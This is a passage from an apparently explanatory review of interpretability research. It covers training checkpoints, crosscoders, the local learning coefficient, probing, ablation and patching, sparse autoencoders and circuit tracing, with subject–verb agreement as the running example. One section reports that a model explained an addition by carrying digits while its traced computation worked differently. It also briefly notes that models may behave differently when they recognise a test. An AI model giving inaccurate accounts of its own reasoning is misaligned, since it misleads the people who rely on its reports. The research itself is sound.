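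Saphra thinks that experiments on the finished network, such as switching off a neuron to see what breaks, can also mislead. If a model becomes bad at French when a neuron is off, the neuron may be handling French, or it may just interact strongly with much of the network. Timing gives a further clue, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. In a kind of model that learns by filling in missing words, she and her colleagues saw a type of internal structure form just before the model began to improve rapidly at difficult grammar.

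She says that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims about a trained network need no history at all. Her example of the cuckoo shows what history adds. A naturalist could have learned that raising a cuckoo harms the nesting bird just by counting the bird's surviving chicks, but it took Darwin to explain why the bird feeds the cuckoo anyway. Likewise, an experiment on a finished network can show that a structure does nothing, while the training history may explain why it is there. Her argument is strongest when we want to know why a model works as it does, or how it will behave in future.

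### What published checkpoints show

Saphra advises repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which requires the developer to have published them. Many researchers use Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). The developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each model was trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, or 300 billion in all.

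In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a circuit lasts through training. One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary". The fully trained models do this with several groups of attention heads, which are the units within a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the answer.

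The individual heads were replaceable. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. A head that helped with a different task by finding the next item in a sequence lost this role late in training, just as another head took it up. The procedure hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model's performance depended on each step of the circuit, at checkpoints throughout training and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores generally stayed above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that directly produce the answer.

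This partly supports Saphra, because labelling that head a name mover would have been right at 20 billion tokens but wrong by 40 billion tokens. Still, a study of only the finished model would have described the earlier procedure correctly, so ignoring the training history would have done little harm here. Ignoring it might do more harm on a harder task that a network can solve in several ways, and Tigges and colleagues say that results may well differ on such tasks.

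Researchers can also misread checkpoints if they look only at a total score. Language models learn early to match "cat" with "leaps", but they still struggle with more complex sentences that people also find hard. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) therefore tracks each type of sentence separately, since an average could hide a model's reliance on a series of cruder rules. Hu and Frank found that demanding test procedures lower the scores of less-trained models the most, so a demanding test may also make an ability seem to arrive later than it does.

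### Following a feature through training

Researchers can use a crosscoder to check whether a feature found in one checkpoint, such as one that responds to plural nouns, was also present in an earlier checkpoint. A crosscoder describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Matching individual neurons works poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

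A crosscoder is a small network that researchers train separately. It takes the activations that every checkpoint produces for the same token and turns them into one list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild each checkpoint's activations from the list, using a different set of weights for each checkpoint. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖wₜᵢ‖

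Here xₜ is the activation at checkpoint t and x̂ₜ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. In the second term, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wₜᵢ is the set of weights that translates the feature back into an activation at checkpoint t. This term penalises the crosscoder for using many features, or for using a feature at a checkpoint where it doesn't help. A feature's weights therefore shrink to almost nothing at checkpoints that lack it, and researchers can see roughly when the feature appears by tracking when its weights grow.

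Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random network before training, but these mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Before then the models had mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow each other. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect repeated sequences or depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

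Ge and colleagues also traced sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". During training, features for plural nouns appeared first, then features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The model needs something like both to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features was enough to disrupt its performance on this and two other tasks, so the model relied at least partly on those features.

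Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied grammatical agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM). They estimated each feature's contribution to the right answer at three checkpoints, as shares that add up to 1. In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns denoting people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. Early features tended to respond to particular fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", and later ones to whole grammatical classes. Pythia's features went on changing after its accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so test scores alone would not have revealed these later changes.

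Early in training, BLOOM had separate features for some languages, including one that detected main verbs only in English. Later, more of its important features worked across several languages, especially those written in the Latin script. Hindi shared far fewer features with the other languages, and most of the ones it did share were for punctuation.

The numbers make these descriptions look more reliable than they are. Bayazit and colleagues named features by reading the passages that activated them most, which they admit is partly subjective. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features and found that complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Both teams looked at one middle layer of each model.

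Ge's result also weakens the argument from timing. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerge between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the time the models learn the John and Mary task. But if most features start to form at around 2 billion tokens, many unrelated things will appear at about the same time. Tigges and colleagues had a better reason than timing to link the heads to the task, because they had also intervened on the heads.

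### Looking for stages without knowing what to look for

All these studies start with a particular ability or list of features. One aim of developmental interpretability is to find the important moments in training without choosing an ability beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six current approaches to studying networks' mechanisms. Much of the work in this field draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the parameters do the same thing.

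Picture every possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, the error that training reduces. Training moves the network downhill. At the bottom of a valley, some changes to the weights raise the loss, while others make no difference. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a measure of how much freedom the weights have. Take a small ball around the trained weights and let V(ε) be the volume of settings in it whose loss is within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks towards zero, in the simplest case,

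V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The general formula has an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε).) A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings do almost equally well.

The paper illustrates this with two landscapes that have only two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the landscape is a round bowl and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the lowest points form a cross and λ is 1/4. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the low-loss area shrinks by the same factor in the bowl, but only by a factor of about 10 around the cross, because 10,000^(1/4) = 10. A good setting in the second landscape therefore takes less precision to specify, so its solution is simpler by this measure, even though both landscapes have two weights.

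Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes many small random steps. At each step it also moves the weights slightly towards lower loss and pulls them back towards where they started. It records the loss as it goes. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

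where n is the number of training examples. Suppose that n is a million, so that n / log n is about 72,400. If wandering nearby raises the loss by 0.001 on average, the estimate is about 72. If it raises the loss by only 0.0002, the estimate is about 14, and the network counts as much simpler.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the right answer, and found it accurate. But a user has to choose how strongly to pull the weights back. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull must be weak enough for the sampler to cover the valley and strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. The paper looks for a range of settings over which the answer stays the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls this pull "ad-hoc" and proposes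 a related measure that needs fewer samples.

The theory also gives a reason to expect stages. Watanabe studied an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights against the evidence. To a good approximation, it favours the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

A simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50. The learner favours whichever has the lower score. At 10,000 examples that is the simple solution, with about 5,092 against 5,361. At 100,000 it is the complex one, with about 49,576 against 50,115. The switch comes at around 43,000 examples and is abrupt, even though the evidence has built up steadily.

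Developers don't train networks like this, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) say in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the general connection "remains to be understood", but they used the theory as a guide. They estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve of λ briefly went flat, which gave five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, and common longer sequences in the second. In the third and fourth, it formed the two parts of an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. A second small network, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples, also went through stages that mostly matched changes in what it could do. Similar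 stages appeared when they repeated the training with different seeds.

This is impressive for a measure that contains no information about language. But λ shows when something changes, not what changes, so the team had to search for that with other measures. With enough measures, some will change near any boundary. Hoogland and colleagues also applied λ throughout training, although the theory defines it only at the bottom of a valley in the loss. They describe their results as preliminary.

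Researchers also disagree about whether sudden changes in ability are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many apparent leaps in larger models come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11 to 60 per cent, which looks like a leap. Internal measures such as λ avoid this problem, but researchers still have to decide how flat a curve must be to count as a boundary.

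### Raising a model on chosen text

Watching a model develop cannot show which parts of its training mattered. To find out whether a bird must hear its species' song to learn it, biologists can raise the bird in silence. Researchers can similarly remove something from a language model's training text, train a new model and test whether the ability still appears.

Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on sentences in which the subject stands next to the verb. A model could learn from these to match the verb to its subject, or just to the nearest noun. Both rules fit every training sentence, so we can't tell from the model's success on similar sentences which one it learned. The rules give different results when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the first rule gives "are" and the second "is". The training text contained none of these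 longer sentences, so the models could not have memorised the ones they got right.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a narrower restriction. A program removes sentences in which a prepositional phrase such as "to the cabinet" modifies the subject, but keeps those in which such a phrase modifies another noun. The model can therefore learn what these phrases are and how verbs agree, but it gets no examples of a verb agreeing with a subject that such a phrase modifies. If it has a general rule for agreement, it should handle these sentences correctly the first time it is given one. The program deliberately discards some harmless sentences, because a few missed examples could spoil the experiment.

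Researchers can also change how often words occur together in the training text. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) trained networks on artificial text, varied how freely subjects combined with different verbs, and found that the networks generalised best at one particular level of variety. The study then extracted 2.8 million pairs of subjects and verbs from transcripts of people talking to children, to see whether children hear a similar mixture. A result about networks can suggest a hypothesis about human learning, but confirming it takes evidence from children.

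Controlled training provides the best evidence in this section about what a model needs to learn something, because researchers choose the model's training history. But it suits grammar better than most of psychology. A program can find nearly every prepositional phrase in a corpus, so researchers can remove them. To train a model that had never read about a mistaken belief, they would have to remove much of the world's fiction, history and gossip, and the remaining text would be unusual in many other ways. Removing only the stories about mislabelled bags would test whether a model had memorised them, but the model could still have learned about false beliefs from other texts, such as *Othello*.

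### The same training, run again

Two training runs with the same data and design can turn out differently, because each starts from different random weights and usually processes the data in a different order. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained small networks 40 times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. In one task, a network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks typically memorise the examples in this task first and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking.

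Some runs needed thousands fewer passes through the data than others to learn the rule. Hu and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with 14 simple measures of its weights and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into a few states. Runs that went straight from the starting state to the state in which they had learned the rule were faster than runs that went through one or two states in between. Runs were fastest when the overall size of the weights shrank by a moderate amount just after memorisation.

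By contrast, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier took the same path. Adding components that stabilise training greatly reduced the delay before networks learned the arithmetic rule, and removing such components from the image classifier could make its runs diverge, so the difference did not come from the tasks.

It is therefore risky to treat one model's history as typical, just as it would be risky to conclude from one child that all children learn to walk before they talk. Saphra also sees random variation as a research tool. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs that differ only by chance, they are probably linked. A single finished model cannot provide this evidence. However, training a large model many times is expensive, and Saphra says outsiders can rarely examine even two runs.

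### Relatives and lookalikes

Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. The new model inherits its parent's weights as well as its design. If many people fine-tune the same open model, the results form a family tree that researchers can use somewhat as biologists use evolutionary trees. Suppose that a base model and all but one of its descendants solve the popcorn story with the same circuit. The most likely explanation is that the descendants inherited the circuit and the exception lost it during its own fine-tuning. Researchers can check this directly if they have the base model, whereas biologists may have only an ancestor's fossils. Bayazit and colleagues cite earlier studies that used crosscoders to compare models before and after post-training.

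But the tree reaches back only to a base model that started from random weights, so it can't link that model to an unrelated one, let alone to a person. Its branches can also join, since developers sometimes merge two models' weights or train one model on another's answers. Related models may also differ only by chance, as Saphra's clusters of classifiers did when only the random seed changed.

Common descent cannot explain similar structures in unrelated models. Pythia and OLMo come from different developers and were trained on different collections of text, yet Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar shift from word fragments to grammatical classes in both. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, as octopuses and vertebrates did with their eyes. Convergence suggests that something about the task favours the solution. But these models are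 less independent than octopuses and vertebrates, because both are transformers trained to predict the next token, and their training texts overlap. A structure they share may reflect English, the internet or the transformer, so it is weak evidence that any mind that uses language must have that structure.

### Evolution, development or neither

Saphra prefers to compare training with evolution. In Quanta Magazine she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing biology with AI and evolution with the training algorithm. She accepts that training is not literally evolution, and the differences are large. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, reproduce and die, while training changes a single network. The training algorithm also calculates which small change to each weight should reduce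 the error, rather than relying on chance mutations.

The evolutionary ideas that she finds most useful don't depend on selection. Leftovers, stepping stones and side effects can arise in anything that changes bit by bit and has to work with what is already there, such as an old city. So her warnings can be right even if training is only loosely like evolution. Selection does matter to philosophers who want to say that part of a network has a function or a meaning because of how training shaped it, so they need training to resemble evolution more closely.

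Development is a better comparison for a single training run, since one individual changes over time and later abilities build on earlier ones. Hoogland and colleagues take inspiration from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down branching valleys. But a child begins with a body and brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a network begins with random weights and a design that engineers chose. Pretraining therefore has to supply both what a child inherits and what it learns, so an ability that emerges early in a model is not innate in any useful sense.

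The comparison between training and development is imperfect, but it is good enough for many purposes. The order in which a model's abilities appear can show that one ability does not depend on another, as it can with three-year-olds. This is true whether we call the process evolution, development or just training.

### Small models and closed ones

Most of these findings come from models that are tiny by current standards, but some of them hold over a wide range of sizes. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learned simple tasks after training on similar amounts of text, and Ge and colleagues saw the same two broad phases in models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the John and Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than the middle-sized ones.

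But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. They may acquire the same abilities at the same time because they have been trained on the relevant examples equally often. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may develop differently. Their study does not show how a model comes to solve false-belief stories or ConceptARC puzzles, the kind of ability psychologists argue about. The small-model results are good hypotheses about large models, but they need testing on large models with published checkpoints.

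Leading commercial developers seldom allow such tests. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give outsiders some access to a model's internals rarely provide training checkpoints. Even with open models, Bayazit and colleagues expect it to be difficult in practice to compare many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The developmental record is least complete for post-training. Tigges and colleagues and Ge and colleagues studied only pretraining, but post-training probably has a large effect on how an assistant talks about itself or behaves when it recognises a test. When a developer publishes the weights from both before and after post-training, outsiders can at least compare the two. When it publishes only the final weights, outsiders can use open models to learn which histories are possible, but they cannot find out which one this model had, so they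 have to work with the finished network.

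## Finding mechanisms inside the network

Many people who study trained networks think the missing record matters less than it seems. Biologists and psychologists use ancestry, childhood and self-report mostly as indirect evidence about mechanism, because they can't watch a belief form in someone's brain. Anyone who has a language model's weights can examine the mechanism directly, much as a mechanic can take an engine apart to see how it runs without knowing its design history.

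*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers can observe and control artificial minds far more closely than they ever could a living brain. A neuroscientist records a small share of a brain's neurons and cannot replay the same moment. Researchers studying a network can record every activation, rerun it on exactly the same sentence, change one number and see how that affects the predicted next word. They can also copy part of the network's state from one sentence and insert it while the network processes another.

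Studying a network's internals can also reveal explanations that nobody had thought of, and that behavioural controls therefore can't rule out. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after a division. It used a Fourier transform, which in effect treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating around a circle. Researchers understood this only after studying the network, and a psychologist testing only its behaviour would probably not have considered rotation.

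Researchers in this field, mechanistic interpretability, often use subject–verb agreement as a test case. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a network predicts the next word at the last token, "cabinet". It has to detect that "keys" is plural, move that information three tokens forward, and use it to favour "are" over "is". Millière and Buckner use this example to explain two conditions that philosophers commonly set for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing (the information condition), and the system must use the information (the use condition).

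### Decoding number

Researchers test the information condition with a probe, which they train on activations from sentences they have already labelled. In Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, the model was BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. Its activation for one word at one layer is a list of 768 numbers, h. The probe is

P(singular) = σ(θ · h + b)

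Here θ is a list of 768 learned weights and b is a learned offset. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and the offset, and uses σ to convert the total into a probability. If we picture h as a point in 768-dimensional space, θ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the point lies along it.

Lasri and colleagues found that probes could read grammatical number almost perfectly from BERT's representations of nouns and verbs at every layer. They also hid the verb, so BERT had to infer it from the rest of the sentence. The hidden position held no number information at first, because the blank is the same in every sentence. The information built up over the first seven layers, so it must have come from other words.

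A successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. The word "keys" is plural before the network processes it, and activations preserve most of what is in a sentence, so a powerful enough probe could work out properties that the network doesn't use. Simple probes like this one reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Lasri and colleagues trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, it identified grammatical number in both almost perfectly. But erasing the information the probe had found had little effect on BERT's choice of verb when the erasure was at the verb's position.

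### Removing it, and swapping it

To test the use condition, researchers have to intervene. Lasri and colleagues erased number by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

Grammatical number may lie along several directions, so they trained a new probe on what was left, subtracted its direction too, and repeated this until no such probe could find number. Doing this to the subject noun made BERT worse at agreement. Erasing from the noun the directions that carry number in verbs didn't hurt agreement, so the drop wasn't just the result of general damage.

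The same method shows where the information goes. Erasing number at the noun hurt performance only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the verb's position did so only after the ninth, so by then the information had moved from the noun to the verb's position. Much of it moved indirectly, through other words. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10 per cent, while stopping every word from doing so lowered it by up to about 40 per cent.

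Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller set of parts in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and measured the model's preference for the right verb:

G = average of log [P(right verb) / P(wrong verb)]

In the intact model G was 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one in a typical sentence. They then intervened in two ways. In ablation, they replaced the activations of chosen parts with their average over many sentences, which removes whatever was specific to this one. In patching, they replaced them with the activations from the other sentence in the pair, so that some parts of a network reading "keys" were in the state they would have been in for "key". Two scores summarise the results:

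necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after patching) / (G − G for the other sentence)

where all the values of G refer to the same pair of verbs, so that G for the other sentence is −3.48.

The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating it reduced G to 0.76, which leaves the right verb about twice as probable as the wrong one and gives a necessity of 78 per cent. Patching it changed G to −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the right one and gives a sufficiency of 83 per cent. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries this information to the last token, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, some of them by making the right one less probable.

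Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences built from a template. It did about as well on sentences from Wikipedia, with a necessity of 73 per cent and a sufficiency of 82 per cent, but it failed on some sentences with an added adverb.

Patching every part of a network one at a time takes many runs. Researchers can do this for attention heads, as in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares maps of the important heads across languages. For neurons, Yao and colleagues used *RelP*, a shortcut from Jafari and colleagues (2025) that multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how much a small change in that activation would alter the model's preference for the right verb. Yao and colleagues treated the results only as suggestions to check with real interventions.

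The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, looking for directions along which activations vary a lot and which also strongly affect the choice of verb. In every model, one direction in a late layer was enough to control agreement. When Schiffman reversed the activation along this direction while a model processed "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When a model wrote longer text with the direction reversed, it continued the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

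Both conditions therefore hold for grammatical number in several networks. This is better evidence than any behavioural test could provide, because a model that only copied the number of the nearest noun would not have a state that records the number of "keys" and changes the verb when flipped.

### Features instead of neurons

A probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. To learn what else a network has encoded, they need to break its activations into parts they can interpret separately. Many individual neurons are hard to interpret this way because they respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

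The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a short list of features. It works like the crosscoder that researchers use to compare checkpoints, but on one network at a time. In the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov used,

z = TopK(Wₑ h + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder uses weights Wₑ and offset bₑ to turn the activation h into a list of feature strengths, in this case 32 times as long as h. TopK keeps the k largest strengths, typically a few dozen, and sets the rest to zero. From the remaining features, the decoder uses weights W_d and offset b_d to compute ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. The loss is the reconstruction error, as in the first term of the crosscoder's loss.

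Without TopK, the autoencoder could just copy the activation into its longer list and learn nothing. Because it may use only a few features at a time, it does best when each one stands for something that recurs in the text. For "keys", these might be a feature for plural nouns and another for things to do with locks. Other autoencoders do without TopK and, like the crosscoder, add a penalty to the loss:

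loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The penalty is the sum of all the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ gives shorter lists but less accurate reconstructions.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed the plural features from a subject such as "men" in "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. The matching features for singular nouns had less effect. They concluded that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, and two larger models gave similar results. This account fits the neurons Yao and colleagues found, which were highly active on plural subjects but no more active on singular ones than on words that aren't nouns.

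They also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the model affect the verb. For agreement, the others meet the information condition but not the use condition. Some of them may be leftovers or serve other purposes.

### Tracing the steps

A list of features shows what the network has encoded at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. The network's blocks of ordinary neurons connect features at different points, but they combine so many inputs that the path is hard to follow. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed replacing each block with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a small number of features to predict the block's output from its input.

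Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built on this idea in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), where each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. For a given prompt, the method calculates how much each active feature directly affects each later feature and the model's final output. These effects form an attribution graph, a diagram whose links run from the input words through the features to the next token. For "The keys to the cabinet", we would expect a link from "keys" to a plural feature, and from there to "are". The graph is still a hypothesis, so researchers test it by changing features in the original network. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* can build these graphs and run these tests. A joint report on Neuronpedia describes replications by researchers from several companies and institutes, including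 Google DeepMind.

The best-known result, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The team found two main paths working in parallel. One adds the approximate sizes of the numbers to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and relies on what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to answer 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

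When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The team found no sign of this procedure in the computation that produced 95. Claude's training text contains many explanations of addition by carrying, so the model may have explained its answer the way an onlooker would, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people often do.

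This finding is stronger than theirs in one respect, because they could show that people had missed a cause but couldn't observe what had happened instead. But it covers only one kind of question put to one model, and a false account of addition doesn't show that every self-report is false. A fairer test is to insert a known concept into the model's activations and then ask it to report what it detects.

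### Several explanations for one network

The attribution graph for the sum is one description of what the network does, and there may be others. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a network has a single correct mechanistic explanation. They exhaustively searched small networks that computed simple logical functions, and found that different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the usual intervention tests.

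A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could work in different ways. It might compute whether at least one input is 1, then exclude the case where both are. Or it might compute whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. The two procedures give the same answers through different intermediate steps. We could tell them apart by intervening on the network if we knew where each step happened, but a flexible enough search for those steps may find activations that fit either procedure.

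Studies of agreement have a mild form of the same problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe number as a mark that plurals have and singulars lack, while Schiffman describes it as a scale with plural at one end and singular at the other. Both studied Llama-3.1-8B, among other models. Schiffman's method can't distinguish the two descriptions because it first subtracts the average activation, which makes a mark that is either present or absent look just like a scale with a positive and a negative end. To choose between them, we need a neutral point for comparison, such as the words that aren't nouns in Yao and colleagues' study. In their model, at least, the comparison supports describing number as a mark.

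Further experiments can therefore settle some of these conflicts. For the rest, we could stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets us predict and control the network, an option Méloux and colleagues consider. This is reasonable for engineers but helps psychologists less, because they want to know which of two processes a model uses, and both may predict its answers equally well.

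Schiffman responds by looking for what recurs in separately trained networks. Three small transformers that learned the same artificial sequences had almost unrelated weights, and the parts of their activations that mattered lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Yet those parts carried almost exactly the same information, with correlations of about 0.99. In the six language models, correlations between the directions for grammatical number in models from different families ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. Some correlation is inevitable, since any model that makes its verbs agree must separate singular from plural, but the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for the number of both nouns in each sentence.

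I find this persuasive for rejecting details that appear in only one training run.

Checking whether a mechanism recurs across networks is less useful for choosing between two accounts of a procedure that every network shares. It can also miss real differences between networks. When Schiffman trained three networks on addition with a remainder, all of them learned to use rotations, but each used a different set.

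### Structure in random networks

A method that finds meaningful features in a trained network should find fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature from the passages that activated it most, then scored how well the description predicted where else the feature would be active. The scores were similar for the trained and random networks.

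This can happen because text has a structure of its own. Even a random network turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "keys" that the network never learned. The features in random networks did tend to be simpler, and often responded to a particular token. Even so, the result means that a readable description is poor evidence that a feature plays any part in the network's computation.

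This objection doesn't undermine the findings about agreement, because they rest on interventions. A random network doesn't prefer "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so an intervention would have no preference to reverse. The objection is more serious for studies that only name features. A random copy of the network is an easy control for such studies, and some researchers also test their methods on systems whose workings they already know, such as a microprocessor or a model with a planted answer.

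### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and what they leave out can affect the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that when they passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Circuit Tracing* reports that when transcoders replaced all the neuron blocks in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time.

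Researchers usually deal with this by adding the missing part back. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but part of that output comes from "error nodes", which stand for activity that no feature explains. If most of the links to "are" came from error nodes, the graph would explain little, even though the replacement model would still produce the right verb.

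Transcoders also leave attention unexplained. They replace only the neuron blocks, and the graph takes the attention pattern as given. This is a serious gap for agreement, because an attention head carries number from "keys" to the end of the phrase, and the graph doesn't explain why the head attends to "keys" rather than to another word. A graph may also show one step where the network takes several, because one feature can contribute to many layers at once.

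Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come mostly from that quarter. The addition circuit is therefore evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how well the method usually works.

One way to avoid reconstruction error is to study the network's own neurons instead of learned features, as Yao and colleagues did. They cite a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues in which circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. A neuron may still respond to several unrelated things, so its role in agreement may be only one of several.

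### What a mechanism is for

Even a complete circuit leaves some questions about the mind open, as He and colleagues argue using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For subject-verb agreement, someone might claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically, that it does so by finding the subject and then its number, or that a certain set of neurons encodes the number. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Marr made a similar point about flight, which he said we can't understand by studying only feathers.

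The direction that Schiffman found shows the difficulty. Schiffman located it by its effect on the verbs "is", "are", "was" and "were", but reversing it also caused mistakes with other words, and Schiffman concludes that it encodes number in general. More experiments could establish everything the direction does, but they couldn't by themselves establish which of those effects is its function. Without knowing its function, we can't tell whether a wrong verb shows that the network has made a mistake about number or only that one state has caused another. Millière and Buckner think this takes a theory of function, which usually appeals to how the state came to be there. The training history therefore remains relevant even when researchers have complete access to the finished network.

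Researchers who want to predict or change which verb the model produces can reasonably reply that they don't need to know what a mechanism is for, because a list of its effects is enough.

### What researchers now claim

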